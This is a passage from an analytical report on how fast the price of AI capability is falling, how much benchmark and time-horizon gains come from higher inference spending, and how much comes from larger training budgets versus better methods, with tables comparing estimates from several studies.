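The quality-adjusted fall came entirely from rising capability, not from lower average list prices. The average logarithm of the price of models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, but their gain in capability was equivalent in the regression to a fall of 0.58 a year, leaving a net fall of 0.51. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

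The 40% also depends on the distances between models on the capability scale. Six of the nine linking benchmarks that Zhu could test behaved differently for models released in different years. Contamination could cause this, as newer models may have seen the questions in training. When Zhu removed those six benchmarks, the ranking of the models barely changed (a correlation of 0.998), but two of the three ways of handling measurement error gave a much slower fall in price. Across all of Zhu's main variants, the price falls by 29% to 59% a year (0.34 to 0.89 in logarithms). Lewis's objection to treating capability as an interval scale therefore matters in practice, because two scales can rank models the same way but give rates of price decline that differ by a factor of two.

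An earlier version of the study, from August 2026, reported faster falls of 52% and 10% a year. It included August prices, which Zhu had taken from live websites instead of archived pages. Zhu attributes the index's fall that month to this change of source. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero. The November version leaves August out of the main result.

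Zhu also withdrew the earlier version's result for the price per task. To estimate that price, Zhu multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it wrote in Artificial Analysis's tests. One version of the index rose by 36% a year and another fell by 38% a year, and the intervals around both included zero. Zhu also had to apply token counts from July or August 2026 to all the earlier months, so the data cannot establish whether the price per task rose or fell.

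CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, also used Artificial Analysis's figures for cost per task and concluded that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. This does not contradict Zhu's result, which is too uncertain to rule out much. The blog post also tracks the lowest cost of reaching each level of capability, as Epoch AI does, while Zhu's index averages over all the models on sale.

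None of these figures includes the cost of checking the work. Commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader called Mira argued that the price of finished work also covers retries, verification and the person who signs it off, and should fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. For instance, if somebody spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt in the earlier example, a correct result from the old model costs $11.60. The small model's price is an eighth of the old model's, but a correct result from it still costs $10.20. The new frontier model costs ten times as much per attempt as the small one, but a correct result from it costs only $7.50 because it fails less often.

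### Why the estimates differ

Earlier estimates were much higher. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score had fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. People often round this range to 10- to 1,000-fold. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. These estimates cover April 2023 to March 2025, and the fastest declines came in the last year of that period, so Epoch AI was unsure they would continue. The newer studies put the overall rate near the bottom of the range.

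| Estimate | Period | Price | Times cheaper each year | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | April 2023 to March 2025 | per token, for a given score | 9 to 900 | 89% to 99.9% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | of running a benchmark, best-value models | 5 to 10 | 80% to 90% |
| Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | cheapest way to a given score | 13 | 92% |
| CatalystNeuro | year to August 2026 | per task, for a given capability | about 30 | 97% |
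| Zhu, hedonic | January 2025 to July 2026 | per token, for a given capability | 1.7 | 40% |
| Zhu, matched models | January 2025 to July 2026 | per token, for the same model | 1.07 | 7% |

Roodman follows the cheapest model and Zhu follows all of them, but this explains only a small part of the gap between 92% and 40%. Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among models above a given capability, which fell by 37% a year for one threshold and 57% for a higher one. Both are still far less than Roodman's 92%, which is a 13-fold fall.

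The number of tokens a model uses probably matters more. If a new model reaches an old score with a tenth of the tokens at the same price per token, the user saves 90%, but an index of token prices does not change. Roodman's measure includes that saving, since it allows any reasoning setting. Counting tokens can also lower the estimated rate of price decline, when newer models use more of them. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their figures are lower than Epoch AI's from 2025. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data leave out 2023, when prices may have been falling unusually fast because the technology was new.

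Contamination could affect the studies of fixed scores more directly than Zhu's index. If a small, cheap model has seen a test's questions in training, it can reach a high score, and the measured price falls even though the underlying ability is no cheaper to buy. Nobody has yet measured how much of the 13-fold fall comes from contamination. The benchmarks with the longest records are the most useful for measuring a trend, but their questions have also had the most time to leak.

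### What customers pay and what providers spend

Zhu's prices are list prices, and customers often pay less. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports on two indices of what they pay. The data firm Silicon Data's index fell 54%, from $2.07 per million tokens in late May 2026 to less than $1 in October. An index from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, fell 48% from its peak of $1.22 in late February. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that Ramp's index fell 41% between March and early September.

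The average price customers pay can fall while list prices stay the same, so these falls are consistent with Zhu's flat index for early 2026. One cause is customers switching to cheaper models. If a firm buys all its tokens at $2 and then moves half of them to a model that costs 50 cents, its average price falls to $1.25. Another cause is caching. An AI agent rereads the same material many times during a long job, and providers save the processed text and charge much less to reuse it. If 80% of a customer's tokens come from the cache at a tenth of the normal price, the average price is 72% below the list price. OpenAI and Anthropic have also cut their prices. Silicon Data's index also reflects moves to cheap open-weight models, but Ramp's covers only spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, so customers leaving for other companies' models cannot explain the fall in Ramp's index.

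Lower token prices do not necessarily mean lower bills. If the price halves and a firm uses twice as many tokens, it spends the same amount. Phillips reports that businesses' token use kept rising in August and September 2026 while Ramp's measure of their spending stayed flat.

A posted price also differs from the provider's cost. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026), Phillips reports that token prices fell during the year while the cost of renting GPUs, the chips that run the models, rose. Phillips attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that AI companies' finances are getting worse. But the cost of a token depends on how many tokens a GPU produces as well as on its rent. If a GPU's rent rises from $2 to $3 an hour while better software triples the number of tokens it produces, each token costs half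 as much as before.

Still, investors may be funding some of the fall in prices. Nils Lehr, another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies have been running at a loss, and suspected that the price curve would be much flatter with those losses added back. But a subsidy makes prices fall faster than costs only if it covers a growing share of those costs. A company that always charges half its costs must cut those costs 13-fold to cut its price 13-fold.

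Even a very large change in margins would leave a rapid decline in costs. A 13-fold fall in prices each year for three years is about 2,200-fold in total. If providers had gone from charging twice their costs to charging a tenth of them, that would account for a factor of 20, and costs would still have fallen about 110-fold, or almost 5-fold a year. The difference between 5-fold and 13-fold a year is large for a forecaster, and price cuts that come from shrinking margins last only as long as investors are willing to cover the losses.

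## How much of the improvement comes from spending more on each task?

Higher spending per task probably explains little of the recent growth in METR's time horizons, but it may account for about half of the gains on GPQA Diamond between April 2024 and November 2025. This matters to forecasters because gains from higher spending eventually run out, when users no longer find the results worth the price.

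### What extra spending buys

Inference scaling means letting a model use more computation on the same task to improve its results. The simplest way is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. Another is to have it try many times and keep the best attempt, which works well when a program can check the answers. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, ten independent attempts give a 40% chance of at least one correct solution, and fifty give 92%.

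A METR note on ways to measure ability (2026) cites AlphaCode, a programming system that solved almost no problems in one try, but over 15% with a thousand tries and over 30% with a million. The note also cites a 2024 study in which Bradley Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved at least once often rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of tries. When answers can't be checked automatically, however, the system still needs a way to pick the right one, and common methods such as a majority vote stopped improving after several hundred tries.

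A typical curve of score against cost per task, with cost on a logarithmic scale, starts near zero because a model with only a few hundred tokens can hardly begin. It climbs as the budget grows, then flattens once the model has solved nearly everything it can. A benchmark score is a single point on this curve. METR's time horizons come from near the flat end, since METR gives models enough tokens to reach a plateau. The UK's AI Security Institute has instead capped runs at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap the models it tested succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

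A new model can raise the whole curve or only its right-hand end. In this invented example, models A and B both replace the same old model:

| Budget per task | $0.10 | $1 | $10 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Model A | 40% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Model B | 20% | 40% | 60% | 70% |

A chart of best scores shows the same 20-point gain for A and B, but someone who can spend only a dollar per task gains 20 points from A and nothing from B.

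Even B's gain comes partly from the model itself, because the old model scores 50% at any budget. Suppose users spent $10 a task on the old model and now spend $100 on B. If we raise the budget first, that adds nothing, and switching to B adds 20 points. If we switch models first, each change adds 10 points. Spending therefore explains either none of the gain or half of it, depending on the order.

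Real models show some of both patterns. METR quotes McFadyen and colleagues (2026), who found that newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, and less by becoming more efficient. Folkerts and colleagues (2026), who tested models on simulated cyberattacks, thought newer models used tokens more efficiently and also kept making progress where older ones got stuck.

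### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

The best-known example of expensive inference is the ARC Prize foundation's December 2024 test of a preview of OpenAI's o3 on its benchmark ARC-AGI-1. The benchmark consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), scores had risen only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. The o3 preview scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

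The larger run used about 57 million tokens per puzzle, compared with 335,000 for the smaller one. Outsiders could only estimate its price, because this version never went on sale. Gundlach and colleagues give the cost as about $3,000 a puzzle. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that ARC Prize later raised its estimate to about $30,000, using the prices of another OpenAI model, o1-pro. ARC Prize now lists $4,560, based on o3-pro's rate of $80 per million tokens. Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost ARC Prize about $5.

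Spending 172 times as much roughly halved the error rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%, but most of the improvement over GPT-4o's score of 5% had already come with the smaller budget. ARC Prize argued that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced these results, which would mean that extra spending had stopped raising the older models' scores. However, the smaller budget was still $26 a puzzle, and OpenAI had trained the preview on three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, so the comparison with GPT-4o does not isolate the effect of a better model.

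The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. The Decoder reports that it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. Both scores are above the usual ceiling for models that write out a single chain of reasoning, which ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* puts at about 30%.

A score like the preview's now costs very little. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists a Chinese model, released on 31 July 2026, that scores 89.0% at two cents a puzzle. Compared with $4,560, that is a 228,000-fold fall in about 19 months, far faster than the 13-fold a year that Roodman found for fixed scores in general. Part of the fall reflects how inefficient the $4,560 run was, since more than a thousand extra samples per puzzle added only 12 points. Measured from the $26 run, the fall is still 1,300-fold. Developers have also had plenty of time to train models on puzzles of this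 type.

The reasoning effort setting is an unreliable stand-in for spending, because a model can cost less to run at a higher setting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on a newer benchmark, in which models play unfamiliar games without instructions. In the standard test set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort for a total of $38,166, and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098, presumably because it wasted fewer moves when it reasoned more about each one. In a set-up that preserved the model's reasoning between moves, it scored 98.6% at maximum effort for $17,332.

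### Ord's hourly costs

Unlike ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which stay the same size, the tasks at METR's frontier keep getting longer. The philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) whether the cost of completing these tasks was growing faster than their length. By Ord's figures, models had grown about 4,000-fold over seven years and come to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task, although efficiency gains had offset some of the resulting increase in cost.

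If time horizons and costs both triple each year, the cost of AI stays at the same multiple of a human's wage. If costs grow faster than time horizons, the best models become less competitive with people on cost. Ord compares the second case to Formula 1, which shows what is possible but not what is practical.

Ord measures a model's "hourly" cost by dividing what it costs to run on a task at its 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon in hours of human work. If a model with a 2-hour horizon costs $20 to run on a 2-hour task, its hourly cost is $10.

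METR's total spending could not be used to work out how much of the improvement came from spending more on each task, because METR tries to make sure that each model has reached its plateau and sometimes spends many times more than necessary. But with its GPT-5 results, METR had published a log-log chart of the horizon several models reached at each level of spending. On such a chart, points with the same hourly cost (spending divided by horizon) lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, since doubling both spending and horizon leaves the hourly cost unchanged.

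For each model, Ord drew the cheapest such line that touched its curve. If *h*(*x*) is the horizon at cost *x*, the two touch where *x*/*h*(*x*) is smallest, which is where

d ln *h* / d ln *x* = 1

At what Ord calls the "sweet spot", spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by 1%. Just before that point, the same increase lengthens it by more than 1%, and after it by less. At a higher level of spending is the "saturation point", where the slope has fallen to 0.1 and the user must spend 10% more for a 1% longer horizon. Ord admits that 0.1 is somewhat arbitrary.

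Human software engineers cost at least $120 an hour. The models' lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, but costs rose steeply on longer tasks. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour by the point where its performance finally levelled off. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, the task length at which it fails half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour. That is almost three times the human rate.

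GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on 2-hour tasks. That is roughly $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much.

Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that unsustainable growth in inference compute was driving part of METR's trend. If so, practical uses of AI agents would fall further and further behind the headline time horizons, because each new ability would be too expensive to use when it first appeared.

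Ord acknowledged that the chart covered only a few models, and that some of them gave no answer until the last moment, so their curves looked flat and then jumped at the end. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from o1's prices, which were high, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. Ord also did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend line, so its growth over time is an inference from the link between horizon and cost. In a later forum thread, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord called the result only weak evidence of a noisy trend.

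A reader in that discussion raised a different objection, that Ord's comparison assumes a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. The longer task may be worth more than that, in which case buyers could accept a rising hourly cost.

### Why a budget is not a cost

In 2026 a critic of Ord's method used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, the critic took successful runs on tasks close to the model's 50% horizon and divided the model's cost by what a skilled human would cost for the same task. This ratio was typically about 3%, with no upward trend across successive frontier models.

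The two results differ so much because METR's chart plots the horizon a model reaches against a limit on the cost of each run, and most runs cost far less than the limit. A run that hasn't finished when it reaches the limit counts as a failure.

Suppose a model solves 1-hour tasks for $2 each and can solve some 4-hour tasks for $20 each. With a limit of $5 per task, it fails every 4-hour task and has a horizon of 1 hour. With a limit of $20, it solves a few of them, and the fitted horizon rises to 1.5 hours. Ord's method divides $20 by 1.5 and gets about $13 an hour, but the model cost $2 an hour on the short tasks and $5 an hour on the long ones.

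METR's data show the same effect. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of 1 to 2 hours cost a median of $1.29, but the model needed a spending limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. By the critic's calculation, this method overstates the hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much, it could also create a false trend or hide a real one.

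The critic then asked how fast horizons would have grown under a spending limit. The critic fitted two curves, one for the chance that a model completes a task of a given length and one for the chance that a successful run stays within the limit. Multiplying them gives the chance that the model completes the task within the limit. The "affordable" horizon is the longest task for which this chance is at least 50%. Since 2024, it has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no limit and with limits of a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of what a human would cost.

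The 3% figure leaves out failures, which users also pay for. At the 50% horizon there is about one failure for every success. If failures cost as much as successes, the ratio doubles to 6%. If they cost ten times as much, because a stuck model keeps going until its tokens run out, the ratio becomes 33%. When the critic included failed runs, the median ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed little for most other models, and there was still no upward trend. But a user's bill depends on the average cost, which a few very expensive runs can raise without changing the median much.

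Successful runs are also a biased sample. Among them, the cost ratio fell as tasks got longer, probably because models succeed only on the long tasks that happen to be cheap. This bias affects the test with spending limits less, because an expensive success counts as a failure there. Horizons grew just as fast under those limits. This test is therefore the best evidence in the reply, although the strictest limits exclude some models and the trend then depends on the rest.

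The ratio of AI cost to human cost also depends on estimates of how long humans take, which may be too high. METR found that its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own engineers. If the human times are inflated by that much, a ratio of 3% would really be 15% to 54% at the same hourly wage. And if they are inflated more for long tasks than for short ones, as Witkin argues, a rising cost ratio could look flat.

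The prices are also rough, because METR's data include only the total number of tokens for most runs. The critic assumed an even split between input and output tokens and used current list prices from a marketplace, which seemed reasonable based on a few runs with known costs. Overall, the reply gives good reason to reject Ord's dollar figures and fairly good reason to doubt that hourly costs have been rising.

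### Longer tasks take more work

AI can cost more per task without becoming less economical. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a person also costs more for a longer job. If one model spends $4 on a task that takes a person 1 hour, and its successor spends $16 on a task that takes a person 4 hours, the cost per task has quadrupled. But if the person earns $120 an hour, each model costs 3.3% as much as the person would. Redwood Research would count the increase as inference scaling only if that percentage had risen, for example if the 4-hour task had cost $160.

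On this view, doubling the spending on a model lets it complete tasks about twice as long, much as it does with people, but only up to some length. Beyond that, the returns get worse. A better model extends this initial range and completes the same tasks a little more cheaply. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post's charts use made-up data, so they illustrate the distinction but do not show how large each effect is.

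The distinction does make it possible to estimate how much a forecast could owe to inference scaling. A model at 3% of human cost can become about 33 times as expensive before it costs as much as a person. In fields where answers are easy to check, Redwood Research guesses that eight times as much compute might double the time horizon once returns have worsened. At that rate, using up the whole 33-fold margin would lengthen the horizon by 1.7 doublings, which is about six months of progress at METR's latest pace. (Ord's two figures for GPT-5 imply almost the same rate, although they come from the budget limits that the critic objected to.)

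A six-month gain is useful to a company that wants an ability early, but it is small compared with the growth in horizons since 2023. It could also happen only once, unless buyers were willing to pay more for the AI than a person would cost.

### Does reinforcement learning lock in high costs?

Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning makes the cost problem worse, because it helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out this argument and replies to it.

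The second part of Ord's argument is that reinforcement learning achieves little by itself. When OpenAI launched o1, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to about 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Since the line on the second chart is about half as steep, Ord concluded that matching the first gain would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much reinforcement learning.

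Epoch AI accepts that longer outputs account for much of the benefit, and that for tasks a model can already solve, adding inference compute is often more efficient than further reinforcement learning. But it doubts the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts and the slopes come from a handful of points. The slope also depends heavily on the training method. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale than o1, a better method more than doubled it.

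Epoch AI's main reply is that high costs don't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about 3 in eight months, or 5 in a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. At the fast end, a job that required a $50,000 run would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI adds that these rates may overstate the progress of small models trained to imitate larger ones, because such models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

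This answers part of Ord's worry, because it means high costs delay practical use rather than prevent it permanently. If a new ability costs ten times as much as a person at launch, its cost falls to the human level in 12 to 17 months at Epoch AI's rates. If the ratio of AI cost to human cost at launch doubled every year, the delay would grow by about four to five months a year, so practical uses would still fall further behind, as Ord predicted. However, the reply to Ord found a flat trend in cost ratios.

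### How much progress remains at a fixed cost?

The regressions by Gundlach and colleagues put a number on the contribution of higher spending. Besides studying how prices fall at a fixed score, they estimated how scores rise with and without an adjustment for cost. They fitted two equations to the same models:

logit(score) = α + β × *t* + error

logit(score) = α + β′ × *t* + γ × log(price) + error

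Here β is the yearly improvement in the log-odds of the score when costs can vary, and β′ is the yearly improvement among models that cost the same to run. If β′ is much smaller than β, much of the apparent progress coincided with higher spending.

The main results are for models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price:

| Benchmark | Data points | β | β′ (cost held fixed) | Reduction |
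|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
| AIME (mock papers) | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |

On GPQA Diamond, a score of 50% would increase to 79% in a year on the first trend, but to only 66% if the cost could not rise. The reductions for the other two benchmarks are much smaller. For SWE-bench Verified, the two coefficients have standard errors of 0.57 and 0.33, so the difference of 0.21 between them could easily be due to chance.

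Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved models on AIME and SWE-bench Verified without directly raising the cost of inference. The values of γ, which are 0.57 for GPQA Diamond, 0.73 for SWE-bench Verified and 1.5 for AIME, support a related explanation. Together, the published figures imply that the price is in base-10 logarithms, so γ is the gain from spending ten times as much. Dividing γ by β′ shows that progress at a fixed cost would take 8 to 10 months to produce the same gain on each of the three benchmarks.

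A tenfold increase in budget therefore had about the same effect in all three samples, but costs rose at different rates. The gap between β and β′ equals γ multiplied by the yearly growth in the logarithm of price. This implies that the cost of running the models rose about 12-fold a year in the GPQA Diamond sample but only about twofold a year in the other two. Spending explains more of the progress on GPQA Diamond because it grew faster there.

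The estimate of one half does not hold for every group of models. For the seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond, the trend was 1.00 with or without adjusting for cost. For the five record-setters on AIME, the adjustment raised the trend from 2.5 to 3.3, which would mean that spending more made models worse. Price and release date rise together in these groups, which have too few models to separate the two effects.

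Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the best score available below a given price. On GPQA Diamond, the models under each limit had nearly stopped improving. On AIME, a model costing 10 cents reached the level of a $1 model after about three months, even faster than the regression estimate. The plateau on GPQA Diamond did not last. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 75% for a small fraction of a cent per question.

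A more basic problem is that the regression adjusts at once for two things that can make a model expensive, how much it writes and how large it is. Writing more is inference scaling, but larger models usually have more training compute behind them. So some of the half of the improvement that seems to come from spending on each task may really come from spending on training.

### What would settle the question

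Differences in task length explain much of the disagreement. The questions on GPQA Diamond stay the same, so if models spend more on each one, their cost relative to a human expert must rise. METR's horizon moves to longer tasks as models improve, and longer tasks also cost more for a human to do, so spending on a task at the horizon can grow quickly while the cost ratio stays flat. Gundlach et al. and Ord's critic can therefore both be right.

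The missing evidence is a full curve of performance against cost for old and new models tested under the same conditions. A tester could run GPT-5 and a late-2026 model on the same tasks, with limits of 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the human cost. Spending would explain little of the gain if the newer model's horizon were several times longer at every limit, but a lot if the two models were equal at 1% and 3% and began to differ only at 30%. METR's note adds that both models and people should know their budget in advance, since someone with a week plans differently from someone with a day.

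The test would also need the amounts actually billed, including for failed runs, and better data on how long people take to complete long tasks. Gundlach and colleagues could not load many of the archived pages they needed for old prices, and they found no historical prices for cached tokens.

METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) uses curves of this kind to compare people and AI agents on one problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

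METR interviewed two regular contributors and estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then had six agents try to improve on one of the contest's recent records. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but repeat measurements showed that their gains were only random variation in training times. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, which is the cost of a 1.2% improvement by people.

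Spending more did not improve the older models' results on this problem, so the newer models' gains came from being able to find improvements that the older ones missed. The newer models' curves also flattened as spending rose. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and that running it again adds little once it has found them. METR thinks its set-up was inefficient, but that a cheaper one would not dramatically change the expenditure horizons. Running experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts, so a comparison based on tokens alone would have left out most of the cost.

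## How much of the improvement comes from larger training budgets?

Larger training budgets may account for about 40% of the recent improvement, although the evidence would also fit 30% or 70%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) estimates that better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given ability tenfold a year, a best guess with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. Each share is the logarithm of the growth in compute divided by the sum of the logarithms of both rates, so the central estimate is log 5 / (log 5 + log 10), or 41%.

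### Why the two contributions are hard to separate

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A method that needs a third as much compute as a reference method to reach the same ability has an efficiency of 3, so a company that uses 10 units of compute with that method has an effective compute of 30. Better training data and longer reasoning also count as efficiency. On some benchmarks, longer reasoning helped about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, although part of that gain comes from using more compute each time the model runs.

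Suppose a capability score *S*, such as the ECI, rises by *k* points for each unit of log effective compute. With *T* for training compute and *A* for efficiency,

*S* = *b* + *k*(log *T* + log *A*)

If both grow exponentially, at rates *g* and *a*, then log *T* = log *T*₀ + *gt* and log *A* = log *A*₀ + *at*. Substituting these gives

*S* = constant + *k*(*g* + *a*)*t*

Researchers can estimate *S* and *T* but can't observe *A* directly. They can't find *k* by regressing *S* on log *T* and the date *t*, because log *T* is itself linear in *t*, so the regression can't separate the effect of more compute from the effect of time. Any value of *k* fits equally well if *a* changes to keep *k*(*g* + *a*) the same.

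Epoch AI's current figures are 14 ECI points a year and a fivefold yearly growth in compute. Every row of this table fits both:

| Points from ten times the compute | Yearly points from compute | Yearly points from methods | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 126-fold |
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 5-fold |
| 15 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 1.7-fold |
| 20 | 14 | 0 | none |

If training budgets stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same pace, the top row implies a gain of 10.5 points a year and the bottom row implies no gain.

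Real models don't lie exactly on both trends, so the estimates depend heavily on the exceptions, which can mislead. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold gain in a month, compounded over a year, would be a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold.

### Same methods, different budgets

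Companies sometimes train models of several sizes with the same recipe, and the differences within such a family show the effect of extra compute alone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. On average, ten times the compute added about 9 points on the ECI, which implies a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency. The estimates from the first two generations were fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 gave 20-fold, a difference the researchers could not explain. Including the uncertainty within each family, the estimates range from no gain to 50-fold.

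Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied the same idea to time horizons, using Llama 3.1 and the Chinese Qwen 2.5 family. Ten times the compute lengthened the horizon about 2.8-fold. They estimated that efficiency improved 3.5-fold per year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37.

By contrast, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes its slope from a regression of ECI scores on compute across models in general. The slope is about 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. Newer models tend to have better methods as well as more compute, so a slope fitted across different dates probably overstates the effect of compute.

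Developers can run the comparison properly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a baseline recipe at several budgets and fitting the curve

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

where *L* is the prediction error, *C* the compute and *b* a negative number. Suppose a changed recipe uses 80 units of compute to reach an error for which the curve says the baseline needs 100. Its compute efficiency is 100/80, or 1.25. The developers found that they could not distinguish changes below 5% from noise, and they required a test of every change at several budgets, to see whether its benefit grew or shrank.

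Outsiders can do something similar by retraining old methods at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models from scratch on combinations of public recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. They studied only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The newest data increased efficiency 12-fold, and the newest recipe increased it 3.7-fold.

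Multiplying those gains would give a 44-fold improvement, but the newest recipe and data together gave only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han call the two kinds of improvement mostly independent because adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in test scores, but that does not mean their savings in compute multiply.

### What the estimates say

The usual reference point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to past results and found a threefold yearly gain in pretraining. They assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

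The highest estimates come from tracking the least compute any model needs to reach a given score. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the yearly gain at 16- to 60-fold. One reader objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 mostly drove the result, because their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with far less. The estimate is useful for judging how soon others can catch up with a particular model, but it exaggerates how fast the best methods are improving.

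Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Many models of different sizes came out in each period, so their regression could separate compute from date:

logit(score) = β₀ + β₁ × log(compute) + period + developer + error

The score is a model's result on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Between the first and last periods, progress shared by all developers raised scores as much as using 7.5 times the compute would have, which is equivalent to about 3.5 times per year.

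| Estimate | How the researchers separated methods from compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | statistical model, pretraining only | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone* | slopes within Llama families | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | slopes within Llama and Qwen families | 3.5 | 2 to 37 |
| MIRI | least compute for a given score | 16 to 60 | – |
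| Mertens and colleagues | models of different sizes in the same period | about 3.5 | – |
| Patel and Han | retraining at small scale | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |

Several central estimates of algorithmic progress fall between 3- and 6-fold a year, but they share data and methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that agree on 3- to 4-fold: the estimate by Ho and colleagues, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and the algorithmic share of price falls in the study by Gundlach and colleagues. The last of these concerns running models, not training them. Epoch AI's best guess is higher, at tenfold, because it is meant to include later stages of training, for which there is little public data.

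Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, much more than the 40% above. They compare Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, which they estimate used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. But Llama 2 was not at the frontier when it came out in July 2023, four months after GPT-4. At fivefold a year, frontier compute would have grown about 13-fold in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. With a 7.5-fold gain from shared methods, compute's share would then be about 56%.

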